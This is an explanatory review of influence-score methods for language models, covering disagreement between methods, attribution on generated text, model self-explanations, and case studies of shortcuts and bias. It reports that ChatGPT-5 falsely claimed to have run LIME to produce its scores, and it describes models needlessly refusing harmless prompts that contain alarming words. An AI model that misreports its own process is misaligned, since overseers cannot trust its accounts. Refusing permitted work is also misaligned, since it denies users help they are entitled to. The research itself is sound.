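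Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on an LSTM that classified news by topic. They looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of these words, compared with the 25% expected from random rankings. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words were in the same position in both lists, which they describe as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words. That description is too harsh, because if one method puts a new word first and keeps the others in order, every other word moves down one place and the measure falls to zero.

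Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreement between methods in their work. In a separate study, 86% of responses either relied on a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or showed that the person didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

The problem also affects models that generate text. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared methods on models that summarise news articles. Attention and DeepLIFT had the highest pairwise agreement of any two methods, at 0.75. Attention and LIME had an agreement of 0.54, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random rankings, which put half of all pairs in the same order.

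### Training models so that methods agree

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that rank correlation exaggerates disagreement between methods. In its example, two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One gives the first six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. The other gives the first six words the same scores in reverse order, and gives "great" 0.80. Both methods single out "great", but Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is −0.43. Pearson's r, which compares the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

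Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's r, but it has the opposite weakness: one large score can dominate it. For the six words other than "great", r would be −1. Pearson's r is a good way to check whether two methods give their largest scores to the same few words, but it can be high even when they disagree completely about the rest.

They also increased agreement by adding a training penalty for the distance between each word's hidden state and its embedding, which discourages the hidden state from storing too much information about other words. In DistilBERT, this raised the average r between methods from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60 on four datasets, with almost no change in F1.

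Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of words for a given decision, so if methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The function min(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample, because reasonable rules divide the credit differently even though its formula is completely known. A likelier explanation for the increased agreement is that the penalty reduces interactions between words. If a model adds up separate contributions, leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same scores for a given baseline. Greater agreement on the new model therefore doesn't show which method was right about the original one.

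Before the penalty, the methods agreed less on texts that the model always classified correctly (r of 0.24 to 0.34) than on texts where it kept changing its answer (0.36 to 0.50). Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains plenty of evidence for the right label, so small changes hardly affect the output and gradients have little to measure. If so, disagreement between methods isn't a sign that the model's decision was unstable.

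*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement between methods a setting that developers control during training. Agreement that developers can set isn't independent evidence that the scores are right.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Two methods can agree because they share a fault. The gradient and gradient times input, for example, both miss an input's effect where the output has flattened out. Methods that use the same poor baseline may also make the same errors. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values give "bad" opposite signs in "not bad" because they measure different things. Work that Krishna and colleagues cite shows that someone can build a model whose scores look harmless even though it relies on information it shouldn't use.

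Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement does not measure the quality of a method, and recommended diagnostic tests instead. A later version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), proposed that people check whether the scores match human intuition for the task, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Disagreement between two methods is most informative when both are supposed to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average τ in DistilBERT was only about 0.09. Neely and colleagues say this shows only that the methods aren't interchangeable, not that either is wrong. But if someone reports both as estimates of the same Shapley values, at least one must be far off.

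### One method, several questions

Nguyen kept the model and the method the same and changed the attribution question. Nguyen's framework for stating that question in full, the Attribution Contract, has five parts: the quantity to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, the way the model generates text, and the tokens that can receive credit. In most of the experiments, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a generative model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each.

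When every earlier token could receive credit, the influence scores, ignoring their signs, were divided as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Markers that set out the conversation | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | 10% |

Much of the largest share went to the marker at the start of the text. The model's own words received slightly more credit than the question did. Reading these shares as a comparison of the influences on the whole answer would be the self-attribution fallacy, because the model's words in the prefix were themselves a response to the question.

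Removing the prefix, the half-written answer, from the final table would not fix this. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and recalculated the scores, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. Integrated Gradients normally moves all the embeddings from zero to their real values together. With the prefix fixed, its embeddings have their real values from the start and only the prompt's embeddings change, so the gradients along the path are different.

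Nguyen also compared scores for the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same answer token:

| Comparison of prompt-token rankings | Spearman's correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible for credit or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The logit and the log-probability differ because the log-probability also depends on the logits of competing tokens. A word that raises every token's logit equally has a positive influence score for the logit but a score of zero for the log-probability.

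The low correlation between log-probability and probability is more surprising, since each can be calculated from the other. The slope of a probability P is P times the slope of its logarithm. At any single point, this factor is the same for every word, so a plain gradient would rank the words identically for both quantities. But Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path on which P changes, so explaining the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the answer is already likely. The different rankings therefore result from the method's path and do not show that the two quantities depend on different words at the real input.

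These choices also determine how to test the scores. Nguyen argues that a deletion test should remove only the tokens that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same quantity that the scores explain. For a whole answer, this means recalculating the probability of the original answer, because generating a new one would change what is being measured. Many methods that appear to compete also explain different things. ContextCite attributes a whole answer to its sources, while Jacobian Scopes attributes the next token's prediction to everything before it, so a low correlation between their scores would not show that either was wrong.

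Nguyen's percentages come from short answers and a single attribution method. The prefix's share could be quite different in a long essay.

### When the scores do not add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along this path, so it leaves out the jumps. For example, suppose a function equals x below ½ and x + 1 from ½ upwards. It rises from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the input a score of 1, which is only half of the change, so completeness fails.

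Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. Across 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Normally, adding steps shrinks the gap steadily. When Nguyen held the experts fixed to those used for the real input, the median gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Switching experts was therefore the main cause of the gap, though not the only one.

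Holding the experts fixed also means that the scores divide up the output of a slightly different model. At the baseline end of the path, the all-zero input passes through experts chosen for the real text, which the router might never choose for an all-zero input.

Although the scores did not sum to the change in the output, deleting the highest-ranked tokens beat deleting tokens at random for 91% of the answer tokens. In an insertion test, the figure was 78%. Both can be true because a deletion test depends only on the order of the scores, whereas completeness depends on their total. If an output changes by 20 and three words score 6, 3 and 1, the scores account for only half of the change, but their order could still be correct. The size of this gap was only weakly correlated with the test results (Spearman's correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

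Doing better than a random order is a modest result, and the scores still can't be used as shares of the output. Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients without completeness, though this doesn't make its scores any more informative.

### Why this word and not that one

A generated word has to fit the grammar, topic and tone of a sentence, and ordinary scores mix the evidence for all three. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate this evidence by asking why a model chose one word instead of a particular alternative. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores are usually highest for the word just before the prediction, in this case "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive scores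 highlight "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

For a removal method, the contrastive score is how much removing a word lowers the chosen output's logit minus how much it lowers the alternative's. Suppose removing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 3 each, while removing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 2 and that of "crying" by 0.5. The ordinary scores for "barking" are 3 for "from" and 2 for "dog", but the contrastive scores for "barking" over "crying" are 0 and 1.5. A word whose presence lowers both logits also gets a positive contrastive score if it lowers the alternative's more, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the word raises the chosen output's logit.

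Contrastive scores also remove one of the choices that changed Nguyen's rankings, whether to use logits or log-probabilities. The difference between two logits always equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. But the analyst has to choose an alternative output to compare against, and the scores can depend heavily on that choice.

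Yin and Neubig tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which grammar allows only one of two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The deciding word generally ranked higher under contrastive scores than under ordinary ones, for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. For most methods, this advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. However, the test assumes that the models rely on the words that determine the correct choice grammatically, so it measures plausibility as well as faithfulness.

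Real errors often lack such a neat pair of words. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first token that led the model towards a wrong answer, and a replacement that led it to a correct one. They also required the model to have clearly preferred the wrong token.

| Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
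|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about one failure in five had a usable pair. In some of the others, the model may have chosen a clearly wrong token but been too weak to reach the right answer even with that token corrected, so a looser rule would have kept more cases. Tan and colleagues found the scores informative for some failures but not all. They chose only cases where changing one token fixed the answer, so the scores may be even less useful for errors that build up over many tokens.

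### Credit for reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the problem of the generated prefix worse. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the answer "42" depends mostly on that line. An analyst who holds the reasoning fixed and explains only the answer may find that the original question has almost no influence.

One solution is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the response. In the earlier example, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", suppose that hiding the birth date in the source lowers the log-probability of "1990" by 4 and doesn't change that of any other token, including "34". The date then scores 0 when the target is the age alone, but 4 when the target is the whole response.

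DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real source text and once with every source token replaced by the end-of-text marker. It then works backwards through the network, dividing the difference between the two runs among the source tokens. It uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs instead of the slope at the real input, which an ordinary gradient uses. Like Integrated Gradients, this gives the correct total for the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat.

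When two quantities multiply, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. For "not bad", this gives the same scores as Shapley values. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Its signed scores add up to the measured difference, so an analyst can sum them over a sentence or passage.

Deletion tests hide source tokens and recalculate the probability of the original response. In these tests on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best average on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces influence through a response, had the best average on the other three. The results are partly circular because the tests measure something close to the quantity that DeltaTrace divides up. A search for facts planted among distracting text provides more independent evidence. In that search, DeltaTrace found 5.7 to 24.3 percentage points more of the planted facts than FlashTrace.

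If the whole response is scored, and the reasoning has 1,000 tokens while the answer has five, words that shaped the phrasing of the reasoning can outscore the words that decided the answer. A source sentence can also get a higher score because the reasoning mentions it, even if it made no difference to the answer. To find out whether a word changed the final answer by any route, an analyst would have to remove it, let the model reason again from the start, and repeat this enough times to allow for random variation.

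### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking the model for influence scores takes less computation than any other way of getting them. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether a "Nikon D850" in one shop's catalogue is the "Nikon D750" in another's. On ten datasets, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B each gave a decision and a score for every field or word in the records.

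The scores changed with the wording of the request. Teofili and colleagues used a plain request, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. The τ between the rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Scores for whole fields were also only weakly related to scores for the words inside them.

To test faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of fields or words and measured the area under the model's F1 curve. A lower area is better. The area was 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own field scores and 0.13 to 0.31 for their word scores. It was generally below 0.1 for two computed methods, LEMON and CERTA. LEMON is related to LIME, and CERTA copies values from other records until the decision changes.

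Both computed methods alter the input and observe the result, so a test that removes parts of the input favours them. This helps explain the size of the gap, but the self-reports still predicted the effects of removal poorly. Teofili and colleagues also tested the models' ability to predict their own behaviour more directly, by asking them for changes to the fields that would reverse a decision. The proposed changes worked only 63% to 81% of the time.

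The researchers then asked each model how it had produced its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, and gave the formula for the weights, though it sometimes said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". It couldn't have run LIME, because LIME requires many runs on altered texts and the model had produced the decision and the scores in a single response. Llama named different procedures for different records.

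Claude consistently described a rule of thumb in which fields that differed between the records got positive scores, fields that matched got negative ones, and the size of each score reflected general knowledge of which fields matter most. This account is more believable, but it is still a self-report that nobody checked against the model's internal workings. If it is accurate, Claude's scores show which differences usually matter when people compare records, rather than which words influenced this decision.

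### Do explanations depend on the same words as answers?

Most people ask a model for a written explanation instead of a list of scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* calculates how strongly each word of a question influenced the model's answer and, separately, its explanation, then compares the two rankings. It covers about 85,000 answers that two Llama models gave to multiple-choice questions, with five explanations for each answer.

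For the eight-billion-parameter model on one set of common-sense questions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. The explanations were no more consistent with correct answers than with wrong ones.

Comparing the influence scores for an answer and its explanation doesn't test whether the explanation is true. A true explanation such as "I ignored the word 'best'" depends on "best", even though the answer did not. A false explanation can also depend on the same words as the answer. A low correlation is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but not proof that it is false.

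*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also trained the models to prefer explanations with a higher correlation. With LIME, this raised the larger model's average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21 and barely affected accuracy. Training only on the best explanations, without worse ones for comparison, lowered the average correlation to 0.11. Improvements measured with LIME mostly did not carry over to Integrated Gradients, or vice versa.

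The two methods also differed on which explanations were best. Their top choice out of five was the same about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures on average. On this evidence, an explanation that matches its answer well according to LIME is no more likely than any other to match it well according to Integrated Gradients.

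### Using self-reports to reduce the cost

The main argument for self-reports is that they take little computation. A model can provide scores in the same response as its decision, whereas a computed method may need hundreds of further runs. Comparing explanations with answers also takes a lot of computation. An earlier method based on SHAP took more than four minutes per example, so 85,000 examples would take nearly eight months on one machine.

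Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid method, Ellmer, which uses self-reports to decide what to test. It asks the model for scores with all three kinds of request and keeps the fields or words that most often come near the top, usually five when scoring words. A computed method then alters only those. If their self-reported scores are too small in total, Ellmer adds more fields or words. Five words have only 32 combinations of present and absent, so testing every combination is practical.

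Ellmer was nearly as faithful as the full computed methods. With CERTA, the average difference was about 0.01. Teofili and colleagues report that Ellmer used between ten and a hundred times fewer tokens than the full methods, although in their summary they claim at most a tenfold reduction.

The saving depends on the self-reports including the words that matter. Relying on them worked well for product records, where the important details are usually obvious, such as a model number. It is riskier when someone wants to find a hidden shortcut. If a person's name influenced the decision and the model left it out of all three reports, Ellmer would normally not test the name.

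## What the scores have shown about particular models

Researchers have used influence scores to look for words that a model wrongly relied on or ignored. A high or low score is only initial evidence of such a mistake, and researchers can check it by editing the words and running the model again. Some of the best-known findings about influential words came from edits or simple word counts, without influence scores.

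### Question-answering models

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied Integrated Gradients to three question-answering models. One answered questions about photographs and was right 61.1% of the time. For the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The model still answered "very" when low-scoring words were changed so that the question began "how spherical are the white bricks", or even "how fast are the bricks speaking".

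Across many questions, generic words such as "what" and "there" often scored highest, while nouns often scored very low. To test the low scores, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". Among questions the model had answered correctly, it gave the same answer 75.6% of the time. To test the high scores, they put empty phrases in front of the questions:

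| Phrase added | Usual scores of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

Every phrase lowered accuracy, so part of each drop probably comes from making the question longer or less familiar. But "in not many words" lowered it by 29 points and "answer this for me" by 11, though both are four words long. This is good evidence that the scores had identified words with an unusually strong effect.

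Mudrakarta and colleagues also found that the model kept 44% of its accuracy with no question at all, by guessing from the photograph. This makes it less striking that the model kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from every question.

Another of the models, Neural Programmer, answered questions about tables by choosing a series of operations. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", it chose an operation that takes the first row. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations by rank. On rearranged tables, the model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

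The word "gold" scored 0.98 for this choice of operation, and "most" scored −0.62. A separate input that records matches between the question and the table's column names scored 1.96. Since that input presumably also depends on "gold", the word's own score leaves out some of its effect. Editing the questions again supported the general pattern. Adding "in not a lot of words" after each question cut accuracy to 10.0%, while adding "please answer", whose words had low scores, cut it to 30.7%.

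The remaining model answered questions about a paragraph, and earlier research had shown that adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph could fool such models. In 1,000 cases, added sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question fooled the model 37% of the time, while the other added sentences fooled it 60% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a sentence that lacks a key word from the question looks less like an answer, whatever that word's score.

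Other findings from the same method have less support. Sundararajan and colleagues reported, based on highlighted examples, that a question classifier used "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)* (2022) found that full stops and commas were often among the highest-scoring tokens when a BERT-based classifier judged a question answerable. Replacing them with question marks lowered the classifier's confidence in many cases. But question marks were high-scoring tokens for "unanswerable", so the replacements may have caused part of the drop.

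### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Researchers discovered without influence scores that toxicity classifiers overreact to words such as "gay". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, started from the observation that early classifiers rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as highly toxic. They traced the problem to the training data by counting words, and found that "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

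To measure the bias, they tested the classifier on fixed sentences, half toxic and half harmless, changing only the identity term. They then retrained it with 4,620 extra harmless texts containing the affected terms. On the test sentences, the chance that the classifier ranked a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of randomly chosen texts instead lowered it to 0.946, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more data.

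Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab. They scored each word's influence with a method called Sampling and Occlusion, which masks the word and measures the change in output, repeats this with different neighbouring words supplied by a language model, and averages the results. The 20 words with the highest average scores included "jews", "muslim" and "mexican" as well as slurs. They also included "nitrous" and "niro", possibly because the tokenizer splits these words and their first piece also begins a common slur.

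Kennedy and colleagues then ran the classifier on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained identity terms. They assumed the articles were free of hate speech, but the classifier labelled about 22% of them as hateful. This supports the finding, but without similar articles that lack the terms, we can't tell how many of the errors the terms caused. The list of terms also came from the weights of a simpler word-counting classifier, not from BERT's influence scores.

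Retraining provided better evidence. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the identity terms' influence scores towards zero:

| BERT classifier | Accuracy on news articles | F1 on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 67.9 |
| Identity terms removed from all texts | 89.8% | 63.4 |
| Weak penalty on their scores | 83.2% | 69.5 |
| Strong penalty on their scores | 90.1% | 66.7 |

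The identity terms' lower scores after retraining prove little, because the penalty directly reduced those scores. The higher accuracy on news articles is separate evidence that the scores had measured something the classifier depended on. Removing the terms improved accuracy on the articles about as much, but appeared to make the classifier worse at detecting real hate speech, where these terms often matter.

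After a method lists the high-scoring words, someone must still decide which of them are a problem. *NLPGuard* (2024) does this by using GPT-3.5 Turbo to label whether each word refers to a protected attribute. The paper concluded that a toxicity classifier relied heavily on words that do. The labels themselves add no evidence that the words influenced the classifier.

### Ratings in film reviews

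Some film reviews include a rating, such as "8/10", which a sentiment classifier can use instead of the rest of the text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) found this shortcut by searching for small edits that reverse a classifier's label. Edits that changed the label to negative removed "10/10" and "8/10" unusually often and inserted numbers such as "1" and "4". Gradient-based influence scores helped choose which words to change, but the pattern was visible in the edits themselves.

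In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested whether influence scores would reveal a model's use of the ratings written in film reviews as a shortcut. They trained BERT on film reviews and scored the tokens in 100 test reviews that contained ratings. With plain gradients, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of these reviews. The figure was 78% with Integrated Gradients and 1.7% with random scores.

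Removing the ratings from the reviews reversed the classifier's label in 9% of them. Subtracting each rating from 10, so that 8 became 2, reversed it in 34%. Giving positive reviews a rating of 1 and negative reviews a rating of 10 reversed it in 38%. The classifier clearly used the ratings, but even the most extreme change did not override the rest of the text in 62% of the reviews.

As the gap between 78% and 9% shows, a high score doesn't mean that removing the word will change the label. Most reviews contain other evidence that agrees with the rating, so the label usually stays the same when the rating is removed. Removing the ratings did lower the probability of the original label, which is closer to what the scores measure.

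Pezeshkpour and colleagues also studied a shortcut that word-level scores are poorly suited to reveal. A model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another may label the pair "yes" whenever the two share most of their words. It might wrongly predict that "The banker is in a tall building" implies "The banker is tall". Every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, so even faithful scores might highlight all of those words without showing that the model relied on the overlap.

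### Which context words drive the next word

Research on generative models has asked a broader question: what kinds of words influence the next one? Oh and Schuler studied this in an OPT model with 125 million parameters, using scores that subtract each context token's contribution from the final logits. They compared the scores with several possible explanations, including pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

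PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than chance predicts. If each word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they occur together with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that ratio is ten and their PMI is about 3.3. PMI explained more of the variation in the scores than grammatical links did, and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) explained the least. The model seemed to rely mostly on familiar associations, such as "wedding" with "groom".

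Grammar still affected the scores. Within a sentence, the highest-scoring words were grammatically linked to the predicted word 56% of the time, compared with 29% for words chosen at random. The figure was about 80% for compound nouns, whose parts often occur together. It was also high (70%) for verbs and their direct objects, even though their average PMI was low, so word association doesn't fully explain the scores.

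When the model predicted a singular proper noun, the top-scoring context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 61% of the time. Oh and Schuler attribute this largely to exact repetition of names. For personal pronouns the rate was only 27%, lower than the 37% achieved by always choosing the most recent pronoun.

These findings come from large collections of text, so they don't depend on a few striking examples. But Oh and Schuler tested one small model and did not edit the texts. One could test the finding about pronouns by replacing a woman's name with a man's and measuring whether "she" becomes less likely. If it does, the name affects the model's prediction even when another word has the highest score.

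### Instructions and political labels

Influence scores can also measure how a word in an instruction affects a whole answer. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of a system prompt with an underscore and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B to answer again. They measured each answer's length, ease of reading and similarity to a chosen topic. A word's score was the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

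Hackmann and colleagues checked the scores by adding instructions with predictable effects, such as "Give a detailed answer", and comparing the highest word score in each instruction with the effect of the whole instruction. The two correlated positively for every model, instruction and property. In most cases the single word had the larger effect. An exception was "Respond in the form of a long story", which lengthened GPT-3.5's answers more than any of its words did alone. They suggest that the model needed the full instruction, including both "long" and "story".

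Random variation between answers makes weak effects hard to detect with these scores. If the lengths of answers to the same prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 words, two answers will differ by about 34 words on average. Because the method ignores the direction of each change, these differences don't cancel out, and a word with no effect on length would still score about 34. Finding out which scores are above this level would require comparing repeated answers to the unchanged prompt.

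In a case study of political bias, Liu and colleagues applied Semantic Scope, a gradient-based method, to Llama-3.2 1B. The highest score went to "Columbia" when the model predicted that a person was "liberal", and to "the South" when it predicted "conservative". They present this as a sign of possible political bias, which is fair given evidence from one example. Because Semantic Scope's scores have no sign, we can't tell from them whether "Columbia" raised or lowered the logit for "liberal". A simple test would be to replace "Columbia" with the names of other universities and leave everything else the same.

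### Scoring a whole vocabulary for refusal

Models trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that contain alarming words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this tendency for 71,583 words. They first added either an alarming word, such as "bomb", or a neutral one, such as "garden", to the same prompts. They then averaged the differences between the resulting hidden states just before the model began its reply, which gave them a direction associated with refusal.

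They then added each word in the vocabulary to the end of 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse:

score(w) = average over prompts p of [h(p + w) − h(p)] · μ

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the refusal direction, and p + w is the prompt with word w added. Zhang and colleagues also expressed the results in standard deviations. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had some of the highest scores.

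An ordinary influence score measures a word's effect in one text. A vocabulary-wide score measures the average effect of adding a word to many texts, so it can cover words that a particular text doesn't contain. But the average can hide differences between contexts. If adding "shoot" changed the output by 2 for a prompt about hunting and by 0 for a prompt about photography, its average score would be 1, which matches neither effect.

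The ranking of words depends on the kind of prompt used. Rankings from two halves of the 48 prompts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95. But when Zhang and colleagues used harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the original. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of words in the original ranking and above 70% in the new one.

The scores describe hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues also checked whether they predicted actual refusals. For eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, they took harmless prompts that most of the models refused and replaced one word in each:

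| Edit | Fall in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word replaced by its lowest-scoring synonym | 5 to 29 |
| Highest-scoring word replaced by a random harmless synonym | 4 to 24 |
| Word with a score near zero replaced by a synonym | 1 to 5 |

The comparison with words that scored near zero shows that the effect doesn't come from rewording alone. However, many of the "synonyms" changed the request. Zhang and colleagues asked two other language models whether the edits preserved the meaning. For the edits in the first row, GPT-6 Luna accepted only 33% and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 53%. Among edits that both accepted, replacing the highest-scoring word still lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 20 points, though for some models this drop is smaller than in the original figures.

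The table was more useful for identifying which word to replace than for predicting the effect of a particular replacement. The difference between the scores of the original and replacement words had almost no correlation with the fall in refusal (−0.05 to 0.16). The shift that the replacement caused in the prompt itself predicted the fall much better (0.31 to 0.80). A measurement in the prompt is therefore more useful than a word's average score for supporting a claim about one refusal.

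In another test, Zhang and colleagues added ten high-scoring words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so some of them may be reactions to a changed request rather than to an irrelevant word.

### Harmless phrases learned from harmful requests

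*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which did not use influence scores, examined how needless refusals might arise in training. A harmful request often contains harmless phrases, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the request may learn to associate these phrases with refusal too. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only their harmless content.

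Before training, a version of Llama 3 with few built-in refusals refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After training on a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten requests more and more loosely, the rate fell to 45.4%. This supports the idea that similarity to the harmful training requests causes refusals, but GPT-4o changed whole sentences, so the experiment can't show which words were responsible.

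Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general examples of helpful answers with 248 examples based on the rewritten requests. On a standard set of school maths problems, refusals fell from 96% to 1%. Harmless phrases from harmful requests probably don't explain why the earlier model refused maths problems. It may have learned a broader tendency to refuse, which the new examples corrected.

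### What the confirmed findings share

In the best-supported cases, the same words scored high or low in many texts, and researchers used this pattern to make predictions about new inputs. They then edited those words and, for comparison, made similar edits involving words with the opposite kind of score. Without such a comparison, Mudrakarta and colleagues might have mistaken the 11-point drop from "answer this for me" for evidence that its words were especially influential. The claims about "charles" and "Columbia" are supported by neither a pattern across many texts nor a comparison of edits.

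The researchers also had a clear idea of which words should matter. "Symmetrical" should affect the answer to a question about symmetry, and a mention of someone's religion doesn't make a sentence hateful. Faults would be harder to recognise in judgments where experts disagree about which evidence is relevant. Editing a word could still show that it affected the output, but not whether it should have.

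None of these confirmations tested whether the scores were the right size. Researchers used the scores to choose which words to edit, then measured how much those words mattered by editing them.

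## Studies of people reading the scores

Researchers who check an influence score by editing words and rerunning the model usually know what they are looking for, but most other readers just see a text with some words highlighted. The highlights might help these readers predict what the model will do with a new text or notice when it has made a mistake. Or they might only make readers feel they understand the model, whether or not they do.

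When highlights don't help, the scores may be unfaithful to the model, which would mislead even a careful reader, or people may be misreading faithful scores.

### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten took part twice, and the students made 2,166 predictions in all. The study used one classifier that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that used personal details in a table to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

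In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for new examples. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new examples again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The classifier was wrong on half the examples, so students couldn't do well just by working out the correct label.

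LIME explanations raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the personal details (p = 0.014), but by only 1.0 point on the film reviews (p = 0.83). Accuracy on the reviews was about 63% without explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the change on the reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points, so a useful benefit is still possible. None of the four other methods clearly helped with the reviews either.

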